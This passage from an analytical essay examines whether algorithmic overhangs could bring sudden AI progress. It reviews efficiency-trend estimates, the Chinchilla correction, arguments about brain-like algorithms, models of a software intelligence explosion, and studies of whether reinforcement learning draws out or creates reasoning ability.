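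The data are also thin. MIRI's trend lines for individual scores range from a twofold to a 30,000-fold yearly fall in the training compute needed. GPT-5 matched Grok 4's performance about a month later with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which would amount to a 244-million-fold fall over a year if that monthly rate continued. Commenters on the post's LessWrong version suspected that a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3, had produced the high average. When the author removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the average dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. He forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

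The 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption is false and that the true rate could therefore be as much as nine times lower. By contrast, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of around three or four times a year, including a guess by Amodei. But one of the three, from *The Price of Progress*, concerns the cost of running models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

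Epoch AI's overall guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50 times. A safe reading is that progress has been rapid, probably several-fold a year, but that nobody knows the rate well enough to base a forecast on one number.

### How much of the gain is better data

If methods improved tenfold a year, they would have improved a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two models' designs are too similar to explain it. Better training data could explain part of the improvement. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that few truly algorithmic changes in recent years had a massive effect, and that better data contributed far more than most of them. Developers have moved from training on raw web pages to training on text they filter,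 rewrite or generate to teach models the skills they want.

The estimates above cannot show whether models need less text for the same result because the text is better or because they learn more from it, since the 2024 formula treats the two alike. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate them by experiment. They compared model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and text collections from a GPT-2-era one of about 9 billion tokens to a large, heavily filtered one from 2025. The newer text accounted for more of the improvement than the newer designs did, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

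Better data counts as part of an earlier overhang only if developers could have obtained it at the time. They could have filtered web pages more carefully years ago, so at least some of the improvement from filtering was available on the old hardware. However, they could not have trained on text written by a strong model before that model existed.

### Methods that pay only at large scale

A yearly multiplier, like the conversion to effective compute, is valid only if a method's savings do not depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that the savings from the most important method do depend on scale.

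They began with small models and removed recent improvements one at a time to measure how much each had improved training efficiency. Most raised it by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements, including the switch to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7. Adding generous estimates from other research for untested changes, such as better data, raised the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

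The researchers then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gains grew with size. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward instead of looking back at earlier tokens. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. By contrast, reverting four later improvements to the Transformer made about the same proportional difference at every size.

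Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^(−p) for the old method and C^(−q) for the new one, where C is training compute and q is larger than p. The factor by which the new method reduces the compute needed to match the old one then grows in proportion to C^(1 − p/q). If p is three quarters of q, this factor grows as the fourth root of compute, so it is ten times larger for a run 10,000 times larger.

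Gundlach's team extrapolated their measured curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. In a run of 10^16 FLOP, the same decade of research would have produced a gain of about 20 times.

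Efficiency can therefore appear to rise when nobody has invented anything. If developers keep the same modern design and train larger models each year, the design's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays the same.

The exact figures are not very reliable. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the paper, calculates a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP and calls the extrapolation heroic. Epoch also notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. The direction of the result is more credible, since other researchers have also found that LSTMs can be more efficient at small scale and Transformers at large scale.

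If it holds, most of the Transformer's advantage was not available on the hardware that language researchers were using in 2012. They would have needed both the design and a far larger training run. Titan, the fastest supercomputer of late 2012, was big enough for such a run. It scored about 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP per second on the standard speed test, and at a third of that speed it could have performed 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in under a month. A large overhang therefore existed in principle, but only for somebody who had the Transformer five years early and could get access to one of the world's most expensive computers.

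*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this idea, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. This is close to the minimum rule from the two-input model, except that here hardware is the limiting input. A sudden batch of discoveries, even from automated researchers, would then bring a limited jump, followed by growth only as fast as developers could add compute.

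### How much compute past discoveries needed

Hardware also limits which methods researchers can discover. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

Many of the 36 algorithmic improvements took little computation to develop. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, roughly a ten-thousandth of what GPT-3 later took to train. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers only had to check that they ran faster. Some of these nine still required many chips for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across many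 processors, needed almost 600 times as much hardware as the Transformer.

Barnett also found that about half of these innovations could still have been developed if no project had been allowed more compute than GPT-2's training run. The share would have been about the same under a limit of eight H100 chips. He concluded that such limits alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

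That seems to contradict Gundlach's team, who expect limits on compute to slow progress substantially. Much of the disagreement comes from how they count innovations. Barnett weights each one equally, whereas in Gundlach's figures the Transformer alone supplies 72 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Someone could still invent the Transformer under a compute limit, but the limit could prevent the large training runs that make it so valuable.

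Barnett's estimates also leave out failed experiments and later papers that checked whether a method still worked at scale. The omission matters most for methods whose advantage grows with scale, because a small trial may make them look ordinary or even harmful. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the amount used per innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, the typical project in 2028 will use 10^24 FLOP.

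### Chinchilla: a gain that was ready to use

Developers who already train large models can use scale-dependent methods without waiting for new hardware. In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. With 100 times more compute, developers following that rule would make a model about 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times more text. A 2022 DeepMind study of how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text corrected this mistake. It found that both should grow tenfold.

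The earlier researchers were wrong partly because their models were small. They also left some parameters out of the count and used the same warm-up period, during which training speeds up gradually, for models of every size. The two rules gave similar results in the range they tested, so the error did little harm until developers applied the earlier rule at much larger scales.

DeepMind demonstrated the correction with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predecessor, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The two took similar amounts of compute to train, but Chinchilla did better on most tests. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this work. Because Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, it also needed less compute to run, and the same chips could run roughly four times as many copies.

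This is the closest case here to Bostrom's algorithm overhang. Developers only needed to use more of the text already on the web, with the same chips and the same kind of network. For about two years, some of the world's best-funded laboratories had unknowingly wasted a good part of their training budgets.

Yet the gain was modest. Ho and his co-authors calculate that the new rule cut the compute needed at the frontier by a factor of two to four, and Gundlach's estimate of 3.7 falls within that range. At the 2024 study's rate of progress, a gain of that size takes about 8 to 17 months. Developers also had to train new models to benefit, and they could make the correction only once.

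## Could undiscovered algorithms arrive all at once?

Undiscovered algorithms could save far more compute than the Chinchilla correction did. They could cause a leap if one person found an idea that made existing chips thousands of times more useful, or if automated researchers took a few months to find ordinary improvements that would have taken people decades. In both cases, developers could use the new methods on hardware they had already bought.

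### One missing insight

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argued in 2025 that a single undiscovered insight could bring sudden AI progress. A group of people can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without help from any other kind of intelligence. Language models could not do that when he wrote, and he expects that they never will, however much developers enlarge or refine them. He doesn't defend this premise, but thinks events will settle it quite soon. If he is wrong, language models may reach human level before anyone finds the insight.

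Byrnes's main evidence that a better algorithm exists is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks it starts out more or less random and learns by one general method. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome, and they changed little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans later used the same brain design to invent farming and rockets. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody yet understands.

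He also thinks this algorithm needs very little hardware. He guesses that one gaming card could run a system that thinks as well and as fast as a person, and could even train it from scratch, with about a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022. This guess depends on his views about which calculations the brain performs.

People might not see a brain-like system coming, because for years it might do nothing that language models didn't already do better. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, which gives them a great deal of human knowledge without having to work it out themselves. A brain-like system would have to build its own understanding, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks that by the time it could outdo language models at anything, most of the hard research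 would be over, and getting from there to far beyond human ability would take between zero and 30 person-years of work. He thinks the method would go from seeming irrelevant to producing a superintelligence in at most about two years. If a single training run covered the whole distance, there might be almost no gap.

By then, he expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of these systems. He also describes a "neuroscience overhang" of about 100,000 papers on the brain's details, which are hard to apply to AI without a theory of how the whole brain works. In Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance would be so low that intelligence would rise quickly even if the AI did nothing to improve itself.

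### How much hardware would match a brain

In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power it would take to do what the brain does. This is an easier target than the emulation discussed earlier, because the computer doesn't have to copy the brain's cells. In one method, he multiplied the number of signals that cross the brain's connections each second, between 10^13 and 10^15, by 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough, given the right software.

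If memory and other limits did not matter, the 16 million H100-equivalents that may have been running at the end of 2025 could support:

| FLOP per second to match one brain | H100s per system | Systems on 16 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.01 | 1.6 billion |
| 10^15 | 1 | 16 million |
| 10^17 | 100 | 160,000 |

Byrnes's hundreds of millions would require a figure of about 10^14 or less, or many more chips.

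The estimate also gives a rough figure for training compute. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP in that time. Grok 4's training used around 500 times as much. A thousand H100s at full speed could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than 12 days. If Carlsmith's middle figure is right, the hardware for human-level learning has been available for years and only the software is missing. Shulman and Sandberg expected a sharp transition in that case.

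The surplus looks smaller when memory is counted, as it did for brain emulation. Even at one byte per brain connection, one system would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes could hold about one three-thousandth of that, so Byrnes's guess can be right only if nearly all of those connections are unnecessary. He also expects his systems to keep learning as they work, so each copy would need extra memory for what it learns.

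The new algorithm might also run badly on existing chips, which work best on large, regular blocks of multiplication. If it needed a different kind of chip, factories would have to make that chip first, and there would be no hardware overhang for this algorithm.

### Why the insight might not be sudden

The brain proves that a good learning algorithm exists, but people may not be close to finding it. The brain's algorithm came from more than 500 million years of nervous system evolution, a search too large for researchers to repeat. Even a short program can be very hard to find, because there are 2^1000 possible programs that are 1,000 bits long.

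The recipe for human intelligence may not be short, either. The human genome's 3 billion or so letters would fill 750 megabytes, far more than the code for training a language model, so the genome has room for an algorithm much more complicated than today's. Byrnes makes a better argument from the small difference between humans and chimpanzees, though that difference is stronger evidence about the last step of brain evolution than about all the steps before it.

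Neuroscientists have also studied the cortex for decades without working out what algorithm it uses. Progress may be faster now, partly because experiments have become cheaper. A low estimate of the computation a brain performs in a lifetime of learning is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and may cost about $30,000 by 2030. Many small groups could then test new ideas at that scale. Cheaper experiments would also let more people notice an early version of an algorithm that only partly works.

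Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely depend on a breakthrough that somebody could have made many years earlier. His counterexamples include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. But probably few people were looking hard for a better suitcase, whereas companies spend billions of dollars a year on AI research. His comparison with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, is more convincing. Able people have worked on it for generations and there is a $1 million prize for a proof, yet the proof might still turn out to be elegant.

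Christiano's objection to sudden transitions, applied to brain-like AI, is that a partial learning algorithm can be valuable, unlike a partial proof. A system that reasoned somewhat worse than a person could make up for it with speed or numbers, so companies would sell it before it reached human level. Byrnes answers that progress can be gradual only if some bottleneck takes a long time to remove, and he cannot think of one that would let a system do impressive things but hold it below superintelligence for long. His failure to think of one is weak evidence, because researchers usually discover a method's bottlenecks by trying to build it.

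If the cortex does roughly what a Transformer does, and the important difference lies elsewhere in the brain, a company might also be able to add the missing piece to a language model it already sells. Customers would notice the improvement, and competitors would start copying it. Researchers have built several alternatives to the Transformer, such as Mamba and RWKV, that perform about as well but not much better. Perhaps little improvement is left to find, or perhaps all these designs share a limitation that a very different algorithm would avoid.

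In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepted Bostrom's suggestion that one clever piece of programming might produce superintelligence, but found no evidence that this was likely. Byrnes offers more evidence than Bostrom did, but his scenario requires four claims to be true: language models stall, the better algorithm is simple, it runs on little hardware, and it goes from useless to superhuman with little further work. If each claim had an even chance of being true and all four were independent, the scenario would have about a 6 per cent chance. The claims are not fully independent, since a simple algorithm is more likely to need little further work, so the combined chance could be a good deal higher.

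### Research that speeds itself up

Automated research could uncover many unknown methods quickly, even without any single great idea. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what would happen if AI could do all the work of improving AI software while hardware stayed fixed. "Software" here means everything except the hardware, including training data and harnesses. Better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would then improve the software further. If this loop keeps getting faster, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

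Forethought's example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

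Now suppose that the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. Ideas still get harder to find, but the doublings get faster, taking 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. That is impossible, so the pattern must eventually break down, but a great deal of progress could happen first.

The quantity that separates the two cases is r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the workforce grows in proportion to the software, then:

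length of next doubling / length of last doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a month:

| r | First five doublings, in days | Time for a 32-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | about 300 days |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | about 150 days |
| 1.2 | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 | about 120 days |
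| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | about 75 days |

Progress speeds up only if r is above 1, but in the first year the starting speed may matter just as much. Even with r at 0.7, software would improve about 32-fold in ten months if the first doubling took one month. Forethought compares that, very roughly, with the yearly improvement in the best AI systems today, which also depends on more and better hardware. A loop that is slowing down could therefore still bring a year of rapid change. If the first doubling took six months, the same improvement would take about five years.

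### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates anything, by comparing past gains in efficiency with the growth in the number of people working on them. The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These estimates are consistent with either outcome, and none of them comes from language models.

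Forethought raises the estimate to between 1 and 4 because better software also makes AI more capable, and because improvements made after the main training run add to the gains. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would no longer be growing.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the analysis, makes these adjustments elsewhere, starting with an r of 1.4. He doubles it for gains in capability, then raises it to about 4 for post-training improvements. He lowers it to 3 to allow for less compute for experiments, and to 1.7 for the loss of new hardware scales, at which some methods first become worthwhile. Finally, he subtracts 0.5 because ideas will probably get harder to find as software improves, which leaves 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. He assumes that equal proportional steps within that range are equally likely, which gives about a 58 per cent chance that r is above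 1. The adjustments are mostly educated guesses, and several are large enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other.

### Experiments still need chips

The compute adjustment is the most important of these, because past researchers had more and more chips to experiment with. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency has been rising 3.5-fold a year, effective research labour 1.6-fold and research compute fourfold. These are rough guesses, not measurements. If labour deserves all the credit, then:

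r = ln 3.5 / ln 1.6 ≈ 2.7

Now suppose that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly. In a standard economic formula, that gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour a weight of 0.6. If only labour can grow in future, then:

r = 0.6 × ln 3.5 / (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6) ≈ 0.9

The same history therefore suggests either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how much of past progress came from extra compute. If efficiency grew fourfold a year instead of 3.5-fold, the second answer would rise to 0.99. The weights could also change. If the automated researchers thought a billion times faster, they would spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments, so more thinking would hardly help.

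Forethought lists several ways to work around a shortage of compute for experiments. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and researchers can often predict the results of a large run from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before a run starts and stop it as soon as they have the answer. But small experiments can miss methods that improve results only at large scale.

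Training a new model also often takes several months, and a new method may not help until the model that uses it is ready. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency rose 30-fold, a run could take a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion more than prevent it, though the first few rounds would still take months.

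### How suddenly automation could arrive

Even if r is well above 1, undiscovered algorithms will arrive suddenly only if automated researchers do. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) measures the transition to automated research by comparing how much 1 per cent more AI researchers would speed up progress with how much 1 per cent more human researchers would. The transition starts when the AI effect passes a tenth of the human effect and ends when it passes nine tenths. This could take anywhere from months to decades.

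Software research is the part of the AI industry most likely to change quickly. The work is all done on computers, and companies already have plenty of examples of it. Better chip designs take longer to have an effect because factories have to adopt them, and building new factories takes years. When Forethought wrote, a leading laboratory had only a few hundred people working on software. Its chips could run enough copies of an AI to replace them with the equivalent of millions of researchers. Estimates of the initial speed-up range from 2-fold to 20-fold, which Forethought calls very speculative. If software efficiency now doubles every six months, the next doubling at those speeds would take between three months and nine days.

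The first automated researchers may be too expensive to use in such numbers. If an AI needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match what an expert does in one second, ten million copies will do the work of only a few thousand people until running costs fall.

Gradual automation of AI research would also mean that some of the undiscovered algorithms are found early. If AI doubled the pace of research several years before it could do the whole job, researchers would find many of the easier improvements during those years, and fully automated researchers would start with harder problems. AI would be more capable by then, but less of its progress would come in one jump.

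### When ideas run out

Thorstad has broader doubts about self-improving AI. He argues that discoveries get harder to make, and compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 although the productivity of their research fell 18-fold. Thorstad sees no reason why this pattern would change if AI systems did the research, since the difficulty lies in the questions themselves.

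However, r can be above 1 even when productivity is falling. Davidson estimates that r is about 7 for computing hardware, the industry Thorstad uses as an example, though this may be too high. Chip research became much harder, but each doubling of cumulative spending still produced several doublings in computing power per dollar. The question for AI software is whether ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows.

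Thorstad's argument is stronger against a long explosion than a short one, because many things grow faster and faster for a while and then level off. In 1960, researchers fitted the world's population to a curve that reached infinity in 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He also notes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts. A 32-fold improvement in software may therefore provide 32 times as many AI researchers without making any of them nearly 32 times as clever.

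Davidson's figures show how a limit could end the acceleration. He guesses that AI software could improve tenfold about ten times over before reaching physical limits, and that r falls by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement. If r started at 1.2, it would drop below 1 after software had improved about 15-fold. Progress would continue, but each doubling would take longer than the last. If r started at 1.7, the acceleration would last until software had improved more than 10,000-fold.

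Nobody knows how efficient AI software could become. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* bases its estimates partly on interviews about how far software could surpass the brain's efficiency. Its author later conceded that the simulations should have used a much wider range for this limit, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same contest with a number like the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

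reproduction number = share of gain that gets through × gain in research productivity / rate at which research gets harder

The share that gets through depends on how well a laboratory can test AI's ideas and build them into the next model. If the reproduction number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later models, but if it is below 1, the effect fades. In Burtsev's example of a finite stock of ideas, the rate at which research gets harder has doubled once half the stock is used. A loop that started with a reproduction number of 2 would be down to 1 by then if its gains stayed the same. A new kind of algorithm, such as Byrnes's missing insight, could also extend the stock and revive automated research that was running out of ideas.

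Burtsev's model also limits how fast the loop can go. With a reproduction number of 2 and six months between one model and the next, the effect of an improvement can double at most once every six months, however many researchers are working. Laboratories would have to shorten the cycle to go faster.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Rapid progress does not prove that AI research has begun to speed itself up. Burtsev points out that a laboratory can move quickly merely by spending more on people and chips, while a feedback loop that has just become self-amplifying may look like ordinary progress at first. He notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently found a similar threshold for self-amplification using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another.

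The share of research that AI does is a poor measure of acceleration. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Yet the company has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The exact share is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

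The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the job would take 74 per cent as long, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace this way. Claude also helps with work that people lead, which could raise the speed-up, but supervising Claude takes time and some projects must still wait for chips.

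In September 2026, Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with an explosion already under way. But those results measure what AI can do on a set of tasks, not r, which depends on how much further progress each round of research produces. To estimate r directly, a laboratory would have to record the labour and compute it put into several successive models and how much each model sped up work on the next.

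## Reasoning models as a test case

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the model that made "reasoning model" a common term. The full version, o1, followed in December and did far better than the earlier GPT-4o on tests of mathematics and doctoral-level science. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the gain to a new training method, not to a large increase in training compute. That resembles an overhang, in which a missing algorithm arrives and makes existing models much more useful. If so, capabilities should have jumped clearly, and progress should have returned to roughly its old pace once developers had used up the overhang.

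### How developers train a reasoning model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a developer starts with a base model trained only to predict text. The developer gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass certain tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. After many rounds, the model tends to write long solutions in which it tries an approach, checks it and starts again if necessary.

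The method requires the model to succeed at least occasionally. If every attempt at a problem fails, each one scores zero and training has nothing to strengthen. If the model solves a problem in 2 per cent of its attempts, a batch of eight contains at least one success about 15 per cent of the time, and training can strengthen whatever worked.

Two overhangs may therefore have existed in 2024. Models may already have been able to solve many problems that they usually got wrong, so training may only have had to make their successful attempts more frequent. Developers had also spent so little on reinforcement learning that they could multiply that spending many times before it added much to the cost of a model.

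### What methods added after training were worth

Researchers suspected before 2024 that finished models could do more than people were getting out of them. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed methods for improving a model after its main training run. To compare them, they worked out how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement:

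compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute that went into training the model, and C′ is what a model without the added method would have needed to do equally well. Some of their estimates were:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
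| Teaching it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Having a second model choose the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training it on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the methods improved performance as much as using more than five times the training compute would, and the extra training usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original run. Davidson and his co-authors ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one kind of task is also less valuable than the gain from more training compute, which improves a model at nearly everything.

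Step-by-step prompting is the technique most similar to reasoning models. It requires no training, so the ability it brings out must already be in the model, although it makes answers longer. But Davidson and colleagues note that such methods often work only once a model is large enough. Much of this ability therefore appeared as models grew, rather than going unused for years, and researchers found ways to use it one at a time.

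### Did training bring out old abilities or add new ones?

If reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model can already do, then the base model should solve the same problems when it gets enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by counting a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

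chance of solving the problem in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

Training can improve a model on this measure for small k and make it worse for large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. After training, it solves one 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only one.

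Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts kept falling.

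Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read the models' working. For 24 of the 25 hardest problems that one base model had solved in a set of school mathematics, at least one of its solutions used valid reasoning. The researchers also compared six versions of reinforcement learning. In every case, the share of problems that the trained model solved on its first attempt was over 40 percentage points lower than the share that the base model solved within 256 attempts. Training therefore left unused much of the latent ability that the base model may have had.

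A later experiment supports this account for brief training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training did more, and when the researchers continued a run that seemed to have stopped improving, accuracy rose from 30 to 41 per cent, even by a measure that allowed for badly formatted answers.

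Other studies report abilities that the base model apparently lacked. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model failed every problem in an invented family of puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after several stages of reinforcement learning. If it made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times, so its average success rate before this training was probably below about one in 4,000. That is too low for a developer to rely on, but it may not be zero.

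Rare successes could also come from combining familiar steps. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training makes each step 95 per cent reliable, the model will succeed about 36 per cent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in roughly this way, by improving small skills until the model can combine them. A critic could agree with that account and still say that training sharpened old skills, since the model could already do every step. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a new ability.

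A model may have all the skills a task requires and still not learn to combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small language models simple skills, then used reinforcement learning to make them combine those skills. Some versions could perform every skill reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution for the training to reward. A modest number of worked examples gave them occasional successes, after which reinforcement learning brought large gains. The examples acted as a threshold for combining skills the models already had.

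### Evidence that would settle it

Counting attempts cannot settle the question on its own. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a trained model behaves in a new way, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the base model lacked that behaviour, produced it rarely or had read examples of it. Experiments with invented tasks avoid this problem because the researchers know what the model has seen, but such tasks may not resemble the work people want models to do.

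The amount of training a model needs to show an ability is another clue to whether it already had that ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that a little data and compute may be enough to bring out an existing ability, whereas a new one requires the model to take in more information. Two models with the same low score on a test could therefore need very different amounts of training to pass it, perhaps a few dozen examples for one and a million for the other.

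For an overhang, it also matters where the gains stop. If training only draws out abilities the base model already has, the trained model should improve until it solves about as many problems on the first attempt as the base model can solve in many attempts, and then level off. If more training keeps enabling the model to solve problems that the base model practically never solves, then training is creating new ability, and the base model's existing abilities don't limit the gains. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would do this. Their models were small, and their training runs were small compared with those of the leading laboratories.

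*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) suggests that the answer may depend on what training includes besides rewards. Rewards alone can make a rare behaviour common, but a model may need search, tools or contact with an environment to find a behaviour it would otherwise never produce. Modern coding agents train with all of these. The evidence from small models therefore makes it likely that latent ability explains much of the early gain, but it is little help in judging how far the leading laboratories have since gone beyond that ability.

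### A small budget with room to grow

Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, so it was easy to scale up. If it uses 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase adds only 9 per cent to the total. A second tenfold increase makes the two stages equal and adds 82 per cent. A third multiplies the total by 5.5.

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) tried to work out where developers stood on this path. The best information came from R1, a reasoning model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, which scored about as well as o1. Its reinforcement learning took an estimated 6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million, or 20 per cent as much as pre-training. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was less than 0.01 per cent, but that model had first been trained on another reasoning model's solutions. Amodei wrote in January 2025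 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for "huge gains", and that companies were hurrying to spend hundreds of millions or billions.

OpenAI apparently used ten times as much compute for reasoning training in o3 as in o1, which it had released only four months earlier. Total training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year. If reasoning compute started at R1's level and grew at OpenAI's pace, it would catch up with a leading training run of 10^26 FLOP in about eleven months, even allowing for growth in the leading run. Epoch AI therefore expected the rapid growth in reasoning compute to end by 2026, and thought that progress might slow afterwards. It added that developers might run out of suitable problems sooner, and that nobody knew how well the training would carry over to work that a program cannot check.

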